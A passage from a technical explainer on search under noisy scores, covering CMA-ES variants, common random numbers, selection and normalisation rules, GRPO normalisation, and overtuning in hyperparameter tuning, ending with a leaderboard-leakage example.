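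Rescoring every candidate to find these percentages would defeat the purpose, so the algorithm makes at most one extra evaluation per round. It collects the noise it observes across rounds and uses it to simulate 32 rankings. If the percentages were exact, the average move would be the same as in ordinary CMA-ES, but the moves would vary less. Softening the weights slows the search when the rankings are already reliable, so the algorithm runs a short probe to estimate how strongly noise disturbs the ranking and switches to ordinary CMA-ES if the disturbance is small.

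The main test used 30 noisy functions from a standard benchmark collection, each in 15 variants and with 10, 20 or 40 parameters. The budget was 200 evaluations per parameter, or 2,000 to 8,000 in total. Wang and Lu added six practical tasks, such as balancing a pole and tuning a classifier, with 50 runs each. Across all comparisons, excluding ties, the method with the probe beat tenfold averaging in 85.6% of cases, fivefold averaging in 79.3% and UH-CMA-ES in 77.4%.

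The new method won only 54.3% of the time against ordinary CMA-ES, which scores every candidate once and ignores the noise. Across the six practical tasks, ordinary CMA-ES won slightly more often, by 153 to 139. The new method's advantage on the benchmark was clearest with 40 parameters. Wang and Lu also chose the probe's threshold using the benchmark functions, so the method's results on them may be slightly too good. Its large margins over averaging therefore come mostly from completing more rounds, which an engineer can also achieve by ignoring the noise.

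This result is compatible with the success of AR-CMA-ES, because the two studies cover different stages of a search. After a few thousand evaluations, a search is usually still far from the optimum and gains more from trying new candidates than from measuring each one precisely. Dinu and colleagues wanted errors below 0.0001 when a single score had a standard deviation of 1 to 10, which no method can achieve without averaging very many measurements in some form. A short search should start with one evaluation per candidate and add repetitions only if progress stalls.

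### Using the same random numbers for every candidate

When noise comes from a simulator, the engineer can start every controller in a round from the same random positions. This technique, called common random numbers, makes comparisons more accurate without extra runs, just as common questions did for the sixteen instructions. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two candidates, the variance of their measured difference after m runs each is:

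2e²(1 − ρ)/m

Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. With independent starts, the difference between one run of each of two controllers has a standard deviation of 0.85 metres. With shared starts and a correlation of 0.8 between their results, this falls to 0.38 metres. Matching that precision with independent starts would take five times as many runs. The gain disappears if the controllers respond to the starts in unrelated ways. It can also disappear if one robot falls early and the simulator uses its next random number for something else, because later events then no longer match between the two runs. Each source of randomness should therefore have its own seed.

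Keeping the same seeds for the whole search turns evaluation noise into fixed-set error, which repetition cannot reduce. The engineer can avoid this by testing all candidates in a round on the same seeds and drawing new seeds for the next round. She must then rescore the incumbent on the new seeds, or she may compare its old score from easy starts with new scores from difficult ones.

### Should the incumbent keep its old score?

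If seeds change or noise is independent, a stored score can block progress. Suppose the incumbent truly walks 3.0 metres but scored 4.2 on a lucky run. A better controller that truly walks 3.3 metres will beat that score only 7% of the time. If the engineer rescores the incumbent for each comparison, the better controller wins 64% of the time.

Rescoring also makes it easier to lose a good incumbent. A worse controller that truly walks 2.7 metres has less than a 1% chance of beating the stored 4.2, but a 36% chance of beating a fresh score of the incumbent. One compromise is to run the incumbent again in every round and keep a running average of its scores. After nine more runs, the expected value of that average is about 3.1, down from the lucky 4.2, and a single bad run will barely change it.

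Elitism, which means carrying the best candidates from one round to the next, has the same problem on a larger scale. The MAP-Elites algorithm is an extreme case. It divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate for each cell. For a walking robot, a cell might stand for a particular pattern of foot contacts. If 100 equally good controllers compete for one cell and single runs have an error of 0.6 metres, the score of the one that is kept will be about 1.5 metres too high. Every busy cell keeps a candidate that scored well partly by luck, so the archive as a whole looks much better than it is. Noise in the measured behaviour can also put a controller in the wrong cell.

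Manon Flageat and Antoine Cully proposed archives that keep several candidates in each cell. New arrivals replace old ones at random, so a lucky score doesn't protect a candidate forever. The engineer can also rescore archive members regularly, but with thousands of cells this uses up much of her budget.

Antipov and Doerr showed that rescoring the parent at every comparison, the usual advice in theoretical work, can be a serious mistake. They studied hill climbing on LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. In their simplest noise model, there is a probability q that one random bit flips before scoring. With rescoring, even noise in one evaluation out of 100 makes the search impractical for 100 bits.

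With stored scores, Antipov and Doerr prove that the expected number of rounds for a string of L bits is at most:

(1 + q)L²/(1 − q)² plus a small constant

Even if noise affects half of all evaluations, the bound is only 6L² rounds, or 60,000 for 100 bits, because a wrong stored score is about as likely to be repaired as created. A score becomes too high only if noise flips one particular zero, which has a probability of at most q/L per round. A mutation makes the score correct if it flips that bit in the string itself and no new noise occurs, which has a probability of at least (1 − q)/L. If the search rescores the incumbent, an unlucky score in any round can cause it to be replaced by a worse copy.

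Their experiments used strings of 8 to 512 bits and a different noise model, in which each bit can flip independently. At the highest noise level, an average of one bit flipped per evaluation, which is more noise than the proof covers. The version with stored scores found the optimum within 100L² rounds in all but one run. On 512-bit strings, the version with rescoring reached less than 10% of the maximum score on average.

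The same pattern had appeared on an easier problem, OneMax, where the score is the number of ones. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) prove in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* that hill climbing with stored scores stays reasonably fast on OneMax even if noise affects almost every evaluation. Rescoring reduces the tolerable noise probability to order (log L)/L. They also analyse a rule that rescores but accepts a new candidate only if it scores higher by a minimum margin. With a margin of one bit, the search tolerates noise in at least 18% of evaluations, and with a margin of two, it again tolerates noise in almost all of them. Much of the damage therefore comes from combining rescoring with accepting any apparent gain or tie.

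Noise can help when the score is misleading. Qian and colleagues prove this for the Trap problem, where adding ones to a string lowers its score until the string is all ones, which is the optimum. Noise occasionally lets the search accept a string with more ones despite its lower true score, which brings it closer to the optimum.

These proofs concern strings of bits, where one flip can create an error and another can repair it. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) simulates a model in which storing scores works much less well. The algorithm picks a random member of the population, alters it, scores the result once and then drops the member with the lowest stored score. Each alteration changes the true value by a normally distributed amount with mean −5 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in 3.5 million is an improvement.

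Without noise, a population of one made the fastest progress. When the error in the scores had a standard deviation of 2, small populations slowed by several orders of magnitude. Larger populations recovered much of the lost speed, and the best population size increased with the noise. Lengler and Ravi prove results only for the noise-free case and leave open whether the best size would stay the same in longer runs.

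Antipov and Doerr's explanation may account for the difference in results. They expect stored scores to work when mutation varies candidates more than noise varies their scores, because the search can then soon find a candidate whose true score is as good as the false one. In Lengler and Ravi's noisiest case, the error was twice as large as the spread of the mutations, and real improvements were extremely rare, so a single incumbent with a lucky score could keep its place for a very long time. The engineer can check which case applies by scoring one candidate repeatedly and comparing the scatter of those scores with the true differences in score between a parent and its altered copies.

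### Choosing the candidate to return

At the end of a search over numerical parameters, the mean of the distribution it samples from is often a better choice than any candidate drawn from it, because the mean combines information from many evaluations and avoids the random displacement of a single sample. Dinu and colleagues return this mean, and Uchida and colleagues use it to judge progress.

If the mean lies at distance R from the optimum of the sphere function and candidates scatter around the mean with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, a candidate's squared distance from the optimum averages R² + dσ², compared with R² for the mean. With R at 0.5, σ at 0.1 and 100 parameters, these are 1.25 and 0.25. But if the good candidates belong to two separate peaks, their mean may lie in the valley between them, so the engineer should test the mean before relying on it.

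Programs and written instructions can't be averaged, so the best approach for them is to save part of the budget for a final comparison. Suppose the engineer has scored 1,000 candidates once each, with s at 2 points and e at 4. The top scorer is truly about 2.9 points better than the average candidate. If she evaluates the top 20 another 16 times each and chooses by these new scores alone, her choice will truly be about 5.1 points better than average. This takes 320 evaluations. Using them to score 320 new candidates instead would improve the top scorer's true quality by less than 0.1 points.

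The winner's curse applies to this final comparison too. The chosen candidate's average in the new runs will show a lead of about 6 points, which overstates its true lead by roughly 0.9 points, so she needs a further set of runs for an unbiased estimate.

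## What do scaling and ranking of scores do to selection?

After scoring a population, a search uses the scores to decide how many offspring each candidate gets, or how strongly each perturbation moves the parameters of an evolution strategy (ES). The simplest method uses the raw scores. In the basic ES update, a perturbation's weight is its score, so recording distances in centimetres instead of metres makes every step a hundred times as long. The spread of the scores also changes during a search. At first, some controllers fall over at once and others walk three metres, but later they may all walk between 3.30 and 3.35 metres. A learning rate that suits the first stage then produces tiny steps in the second.

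Rescaling the scores in every round solves both problems. It also discards information, and the loss depends on the rule.

### Five rules and one outlier

Suppose five controllers move a simulated robot 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 metres. With the last controller, the robot's foot got stuck in the floor, and the simulator flung the robot forward.

- Proportional selection gives each candidate a share of the offspring equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores.
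- Z-score normalisation subtracts the mean (6 metres here) and divides by the standard deviation (7.07 metres).
- Centred ranks replace the scores with evenly spaced numbers from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best.
- Truncation keeps a fixed fraction of the population, here the top 40%, and gives every survivor the same number of offspring.
- A tournament draws a few candidates at random, here two, and lets the one with the highest score reproduce.

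| Score | Proportional share | Z-score | Centred rank | Truncation share | Tournament share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | −0.71 | −0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | −0.57 | −0.25 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 13% | −0.28 | 0.25 | 50% | 30% |
| 20 | 67% | 1.98 | 0.50 | 50% | 40% |

The shares are average fractions of the next generation. An ES update uses z-scores or ranks as weights, and a negative weight moves the parameters away from the corresponding perturbation.

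Proportional selection uses the full size of each score, so the faulty run gets two thirds of the offspring. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the engineer measured from a line 100 metres further back, every score would rise by 100 and the shares would range only from 19% to 23%. In an ES with raw scores, a constant added to every score multiplies the sum of all the perturbations in the update. That sum is zero on average but not in any single round, so the constant adds noise to every step.

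Z-scores remove the starting point and the unit but keep the relative sizes of the gaps. The outlier inflates the standard deviation, which squeezes the other scores together. The controllers that walked 1 and 4 metres are 0.42 apart here, but would be 2.12 apart if the last one had walked 5 metres. No z-score among N candidates can exceed √(N − 1), which limits the outlier's own weight. This limit is 2 for five candidates and almost 32 for a thousand, so a large population gives little protection against a single absurd score.

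Ranking gives the faulty run the same weight as if the robot had walked 4.1 metres. Any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking logarithms, leaves the ranks unchanged. But ranking would also give a real breakthrough no more weight than a narrow win. CMA-ES has the same drawback, since it too uses only the order of the scores.

Truncation keeps even less information because it records only which side of the cut a candidate falls on. It treats 4 and 20 metres as equal, and does the same with 1 and 3. Tournaments of two give candidates shares of the selections that rise evenly with rank, so on average they use the same information as centred ranks, though the random draws add scatter. Larger tournaments give more of the selections to the top-ranked candidates.

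### How noise changes the goal

Suppose candidate A's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and candidate B's average 9 with a standard deviation of 4. If the engineer wants the highest average, she should keep A. But if her search keeps only candidates that score above 12, B passes about 23% of the time and A about 2%. In a population with equal numbers of both, 91% of the survivors would be copies of B.

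*The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) shows which candidate wins under each selection rule. Its model has an infinite population and no mutation, and every candidate gets a new score in each generation.

Under proportional selection, each generation multiplies a candidate's share of the population by its mean score divided by the population's mean score. The candidate with the highest expected score therefore takes over, however variable its scores are. If A's scores average 10 and B's average 9, A's share grows relative to B's by a factor of 10/9 per generation, so A takes 44 generations to go from half the population to 99%. Proportional selection requires non-negative scores, and about 1% of B's would be negative. Adding 10 to every score makes negative scores very rare, but it also reduces the factor to 20/19, so A then takes 90 generations.

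Truncation leads to a different winner. If the search keeps the top 10%, the candidate whose own top 10% of scores starts highest takes over. That level is 11.3 for A and 14.1 for B, so B wins. If the search keeps the top half, the candidate with the higher median wins. The median is 10 for A and 9 for B, so A wins. For these two candidates, the winner changes from B to A when the search keeps about 37%. Statisticians call these score levels order statistics, and the proof shows that truncation optimises the one that matches the fraction kept.

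Tournament selection does not necessarily optimise a fixed quantity. For example, candidate A might beat candidate B in 60% of direct comparisons, so A spreads in tournaments of two. But in tournaments of five, a single B among four As might win about 31% of the time, more than the 20% expected by chance, so B spreads instead. With three or more candidates, the population can even cycle among them.

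Goschin and colleagues demonstrated this with a dice game called Die4. The player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the points, but a roll of 4 ends the game with a score of zero. Each candidate is a target total at which to stop. Stopping at 17 or 18 gives the highest average score, stopping at 11 gives the highest median, and stopping at 42 gives the highest 90th percentile. The first simulations used 100 candidates and allowed only the targets 10, 16 and 22. Target 10 took over when the search kept the top half of candidates, and target 22 took over when it kept the top tenth. Proportional selection strongly favoured 16.

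In tournaments of two, target 16 beats target 10 in 53.5% of games, 10 beats 22 in 54.8%, and 22 beats 16 in 50.4%. The infinite-population model therefore cycles through the three targets without settling.

Small populations follow the theory less closely. With all targets from 1 to 64 allowed and the top half kept, 200 candidates were enough to reach the predicted target in most runs of 1,000 generations. When the search kept only the top tenth, reaching the predicted target took more than 1,000 candidates, and results were very erratic with fewer than 400. Severe truncation in a small population therefore favours variable candidates but does not reliably find the one with the best top tenth.

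If every candidate has the same normally distributed noise, the choice of rule does not change the goal, because the candidate with the highest mean also has the highest median and is highest on every other order statistic. That is the usual assumption in theoretical work, but a robot's fast gait may well be more erratic than its slow one. Averaging repeated scores reduces the conflict. If A and B are each judged on the average of 16 scores, truncation favours B only when it keeps less than about 9% of the population.

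Evolution strategies have the same problem. Suppose one controller walks 3.4 metres in nine runs out of ten and falls at the start of the other, while a second controller always walks 3.2 metres. The first averages only 3.06 metres, so raw scores favour the second. Ranks favour the first, because it wins nine comparisons out of ten and a fall counts the same as any other loss. If the population is large, z-scores favour the second, as raw scores do, because dividing all the scores by nearly the same number in every round doesn't change which controller has the higher average.

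### An experiment with two pairs

Z-scores have another weakness in small populations. Cho and Han (2026) studied it in searches over the weights of language models, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They started from conflicting earlier results, in which one group had improved a model with a single plus-and-minus pair of perturbations per round, while another seemed to need a population of about 30.

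The two groups used different scores. The first used cross-entropy, here the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Almost any change in the weights alters this score slightly. The second group marked each answer right or wrong. With 16 questions, that score can take only 17 values, so two perturbed models often tie.

The raw ES update for pairs weights each perturbation by Δᵢ, the difference in score between the plus and minus versions of pair i. The normalised version replaces Δᵢ with its z-score among all the pairs in the round.

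With two pairs, the mean lies halfway between Δ₁ and Δ₂, so each lies half the gap away from it. The standard deviation is also half the gap. The z-scores are therefore always +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap. (Some programs use the sample formula for the standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 instead.)

Suppose the second pair ties and the first pair differs by one question out of 16. The raw weights are then 0.0625 and 0. If the first pair differs by eight questions instead, the raw weights are 0.5 and 0, and the raw update is eight times as long. The normalised update has the same length in both cases. Subtracting the mean can also reverse a weight's sign. If the two differences are 0.25 and 0.125, both perturbations improved the score, but the second gets a weight of −1, so the parameters move away from it.

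### How often a pair ties

Cho and Han first checked whether ties alone could explain the failure of small populations. Let p be the model's accuracy and b the number of questions in the batch. Let ρ be the correlation between the two perturbed models' results on the same questions, which is high if they get the same ones right and wrong. The probability of a tie is then approximately:

q ≈ 1/√(4π · b · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

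The formula treats the pair's difference as a sum over questions. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1, with mean zero and variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The sum over b questions is roughly normal, so the probability that it is exactly zero is close to the height of the normal curve at its centre.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters tested on 16 questions, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424, which gives a tie probability q of 0.186. Direct measurement with 200 pairs gave 0.19. If pairs tie independently, the probability that both pairs in a round tie is 0.19², or about 3.6%. At least one pair carries some signal in more than 96% of rounds, so ties are too rare to explain a collapse.

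Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, the formula differed from the measured tie rate q by 0.02 on average. The highest measured rate was 0.495, for the 7-billion-parameter model with four questions. Even at that rate, five pairs gave at least a 95% chance that one or more would not tie. The formula treats all questions as equally difficult, but ties become much more common when the model nearly always solves some questions and almost never solves the rest. Measuring q directly is safer and takes 6,400 answers with 200 pairs and 16 questions. A low q does not guarantee progress, because a difference in score may still point in a useless direction.

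### What the ablation showed

Cho and Han ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to find out what it contributes. They ran the search with two pairs and right-or-wrong scoring, once with z-scores and once with raw differences. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two tasks, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and sorting questions by type (TREC). Each run had 200 rounds of 16 questions, with the perturbation scale and learning rate both set to 0.001, and they repeated each combination with three random seeds.

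With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. With raw differences, it improved in five and stayed level in the sixth, the smallest model on the mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 55% on mathematics.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause of this large difference. Both versions used the same learning rate, although their weights had very different sizes. With the measured p and ρ of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a typical raw difference is about 0.13, so the normalised steps were roughly five to seven times as long as the raw ones. A smaller learning rate might have prevented some of the collapses. The raw version, as Cho and Han define it, also doesn't subtract the mean, so the division may not be the only cause.

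The researchers avoid claiming that two pairs are always enough, or that normalisation explains why the earlier group needed about 30. In their own normalised runs, four pairs also failed and larger populations were more stable, but they did not repeat that comparison with raw differences.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. On the same mathematics problems, z-scores gave higher training scores than no normalisation throughout the run. Their version scores each perturbation on its own instead of in pairs, which probably explains much of the disagreement. If the perturbed models score around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a raw update gives every perturbation a weight near 0.70, and this common part is about 23 times as large as the differences that carry information. Z-scores remove the common part, but subtracting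 the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would remove it too. The common part also cancels when perturbations are scored in plus-and-minus pairs. A comparison that switched the subtraction and the division on and off separately, with a learning rate tuned for each version, would show how much the division matters.

### When the spread is almost zero

Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) show in *ESSAM* that, without noise and with small perturbations, the standard deviation of the scores is approximately σ times the length of the gradient, which measures how steep the slope is. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes steps about equally long on steep and gentle slopes, so the search can keep moving across a nearly flat region where raw updates would almost stop.

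Normalisation causes trouble when noise accounts for most of the spread in scores. Suppose that early in the search, the true distances of the perturbed controllers have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. The scores then have a standard deviation of just over 0.5 metres. Normalisation rescales this to 1, which gives the noise a standard deviation of only 0.04. Later, near a peak, the standard deviation of the true distances falls to 0.01 metres while that of the error stays at 0.02, so the noise after normalisation has a standard deviation of 0.89. Raw weights would be about 22 times smaller by this point, but the z-scores are as large as before, so the search takes full-length steps in mostly random directions.

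Cho and Han describe ES with raw scores as self-annealing, because its steps shrink as the differences between scores shrink. Ranking removes this property, because ranks always run from −0.5 to 0.5, however close the scores are. CMA-ES can work with ranks because it separately adjusts how widely it samples.

Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A tiny constant prevents a crash when all scores are equal but does little when the spread is merely small. Cho and Han suggest, but did not test, dividing by either the standard deviation or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. A natural minimum would be the spread the engineer gets when she scores a single candidate repeatedly.

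### The dispute over GRPO

Reinforcement-learning researchers have argued about the same division. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a language model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker scores each answer. GRPO turns these scores into z-scores within the group, then uses gradients to make answers with positive z-scores more likely and those with negative z-scores less likely. GRPO compares several answers from one model, whereas an ES compares several perturbed models.

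Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Almost all the answers to such a question are right, or almost all are wrong, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the update. Normalising over a whole batch of questions would avoid this, because every question would share one divisor. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the group's mean but removes both the division by the standard deviation and GRPO's division by the length of each answer. They report that it prevents wrong answers from growing ever longer, but this is little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation, because the change in length normalisation explains that result more directly.

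Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the exact effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation when answers are scored right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. With the division, the update equals σ times the difference between the average gradient directions of the right and wrong answers. Without it, the update equals σ² times that difference.

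| Right answers out of 8 | Multiplier without division | Multiplier with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Evenly split questions have the largest multiplier with or without the division. The division narrows the gap, raising the multiplier for a question with one right answer from 44% of the maximum to 66%.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. Training without the division maximises the average probability of a correct answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with the division, the objective is close to the average of arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of success on a question. Raising p from 1% to 2% then increases the objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. An engineer who wants the highest average accuracy should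 object to this, but one who wants progress on the hardest questions may not.

Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions and found that GRPO improved on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Each simulated question had its own adjustable number, so the simulation left out how learning one question can help or harm another in a real language model.

Neither version learns from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, which is GRPO's equivalent of a tied pair. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers has this problem with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, this affects 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the overall figure at 44% on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

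The remaining groups are also a biased sample. For the same question, groups that contain both right and wrong answers have an average success rate of about 15%, compared with 5% across all groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias from keeping only these groups but doesn't remove it.

With right-or-wrong scores, dividing by the standard deviation has a limited effect. In a group of eight, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33 and the largest is 0.50, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Finer scores allow smaller standard deviations and therefore larger changes in weight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to write lists of recommendations and considers scoring them by the share of people who named a recommended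 item. If 40 people respond, each vote adds 1/40 to a list's score. A group in which one list gets one vote and the others none then has the same z-scores as a group in which one list gets all 40 and the others none.

One training run with such scores diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and controlled list length, trained normally, so the paper treats the fortyfold enlargement as a worst case. The scores in Cho and Han's search are also averages, over 16 questions, so they can differ by very small amounts. This makes their problem closer to that of the recommendation lists than to that of ordinary GRPO with right-or-wrong scores.

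With groups of two, GRPO discards the size of the gap between scores, just as an ES does with two pairs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points this out for scores that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a diversity bonus. In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In one calculation, it shifted the final mix of two answers by up to 19 percentage points. Trained models with nine billion parameters ended within one point of the predictions for groups of four and eight.

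An ES usually averages each model's scores over the questions before normalising, so a model that solves eight easy questions gets the same score as one that solves eight hard ones. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to questions that few perturbed models have solved in the past, then applies z-scores as usual. Average accuracy on GSM8K across five models rose from 72.1% to 73.5%. The method also repeats difficult questions during training, so the weights may account for only part of the gain.

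### Choosing a rule

Raw differences work better when the engineer has only a few plus-and-minus pairs and the score has a fixed range, such as accuracy from 0 to 1. Small differences then produce small steps, and no single score can be extreme. She has to tune the learning rate for that score and should retune it if she changes the task. Without pairs, she should subtract the population's mean before using the scores as weights.

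Z-scores suit larger populations whose scores change scale during the search but contain no extreme values. Thirty perturbations are enough for a usable estimate of the standard deviation, but with only two the result is meaningless. A practitioner should watch the standard deviation before normalisation. If it falls to the standard deviation of repeated scores of a single candidate, the search needs a smaller learning rate or more accurate scores, because normalisation will otherwise keep the steps at full length.

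Ranks are safest when a few scores may be wildly wrong, as with the robot that the simulator flung 20 metres. They are a poor choice when rare disasters or large successes matter, because ranking discards the size of both. Right-or-wrong scores on a small batch also produce many ties. Breaking these ties arbitrarily gives equally scored candidates different ranks, so tied candidates should share the average of their ranks.

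Programs and written instructions can't be averaged, so engineers usually choose between truncation and tournaments for them. If some candidates have much noisier scores than others, engineers should keep a larger fraction of the population or use small tournaments, and average several scores for each candidate before discarding most of the population.

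## How badly does hyperparameter tuning overfit its validation data?

Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as the learning rate of a neural network or the depth of a decision tree. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. To tune the hyperparameters, an engineer trains a model with each of many configurations, scores every model on validation data held out from its training, and keeps the configuration with the best score. The validation data are her selection set. She normally uses the same rows for every configuration, so the scores contain fixed-set error.

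Hyperparameter tuning is the best-measured search of this kind. Several research groups have published records of large tuning runs that include each configuration's scores on the validation data and on a held-out test set. Anyone can replay a run and, at each step, use the test scores to estimate the true quality of the configuration with the best validation score so far.

### An optimistic score or a worse choice

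Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two effects that people often call by the same name. Both definitions use error rates, so lower is better:

- Meta-overfitting is the incumbent's true error minus its validation error.
- Overtuning is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far.

Meta-overfitting makes the reported score too good, as the winner's curse does. Overtuning means that the engineer would have had a better model if she had stopped earlier. The following invented searches have the same validation errors and differ only in the last true error:

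| Configuration | Validation error | True error, search A | True error, search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 20% | 26% | 30% |

In search A, meta-overfitting doubles from 3 to 6 points, but overtuning stays at zero because each new incumbent really is better than the last. In search B, the fourth configuration replaces a better one, so overtuning is 2 points. A gap that is the same for every configuration cannot cause overtuning, because it doesn't change their ranking.

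Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement over the first configuration so that they can compare tasks. In search B the ratio is 2/5, so the search has lost 40% of what it had gained. If the fourth configuration had a true error of 34%, the ratio would be 6/5, and the engineer would have done better to keep her first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call ratios above 1 severe.

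Tuning can overtune and still be much better than not tuning. In one of the paper's examples, a single untuned configuration has a true error of 35% and, by definition, no overtuning. A search over ten configurations passes through an incumbent with a true error of 20% and ends on one with 22%, so it overtunes by 2 points but still beats the untuned configuration by 13 points.

### How often it happens

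Cawley and Talbot warned about this overfitting in 2010. According to Schneider and colleagues, Cawley and Talbot's experiments on synthetic data showed validation scores improving while test scores got worse. The evidence from real data was more limited and came from a method that predicts from the similarity between examples. Giving each input variable its own adjustable width, instead of using one width for all of them, could improve the fit to the validation data but worsen results on the test set.

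Schneider and colleagues looked for the effect in seven published collections of tuning runs. Most use tabular data, and some use images or text. The runs contain from about 29 to 62,208 configurations, in random order. The researchers first removed the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent beat the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001, on a scale where accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless ratios.

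About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, in 70% the search lost less than a tenth of its gain, and about 10% showed severe overtuning. Overtuning varied widely between collections. One, with small neural networks on four regression datasets, showed almost none, while two others showed it in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

The 10% amounts to about 6% of all runs, but the true share could be higher, because some of the removed runs may also have ended below their starting point. Noise in the test scores has the opposite effect and inflates the measured overtuning. If two incumbents are equally good, the earlier one will have the better test score about half the time, and the run will falsely show overtuning. One of the seven collections, from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler,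 Schneider and colleagues, 2024), used test sets of 5,000 rows. At that size, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Configurations share much of this error, but it is large compared with a threshold of 0.1 points, so some of the mild cases are probably noise.

### What raises or lowers the risk

Nagler and colleagues varied the learning algorithm, metric, amount of data and validation method in every combination, so their runs also let us compare causes of overfitting. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 of these runs, each a random search over 500 configurations. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers.

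| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| The same, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |

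In 5-fold cross-validation, the engineer divides the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, scores each model on the part it left out, and averages the scores. Log loss scores the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

The 80/20 split that Nagler and colleagues used leaves only 100 rows of a 500-row dataset for validation, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 5,000 rows, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

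CatBoost builds many small decision trees, whereas an elastic net is a linear model with few hyperparameters. The fifteenfold difference may overstate the harm, because relative overtuning can also be large when tuning gained little. Test regret, the gap between the chosen configuration and the truly best one tried, does not divide by that gain. By this measure, CatBoost lost 0.007 more than the elastic net, and a neural network lost 0.012 more, although the network's relative overtuning was much lower than CatBoost's.

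Longer searches overtune more often, but the increase levels off. In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning roughly double over the first 250 configurations and then hardly change.

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. Schneider and colleagues compared two such methods, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search over 250 configurations. The odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but when overtuning occurred it was about a quarter smaller than with random search. They also describe a comparison by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimisation had more meta-overfitting than random search, making its reported results more optimistic, but chose models with slightly better test scores.

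### What a test set can leak

In theory, a search that learns from earlier scores can overfit much more than this. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, contrast such a search with an experimenter who designs all her models before testing any. If she tests k models on n items, a standard bound gives a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of its true value. With 10,000 items, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for a thousand.

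If she can see the scores as she goes, she can extract the hidden answers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) discusses an attack of this kind, which works as follows on 10,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit 500 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Reverse every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the lists now give.

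The last submission will score about 57%, though its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The best of the 500 random lists would score only about 51.5%. Each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines this information. The excess grows with √(k/n), much faster than the logarithm in the bound for models designed in advance.

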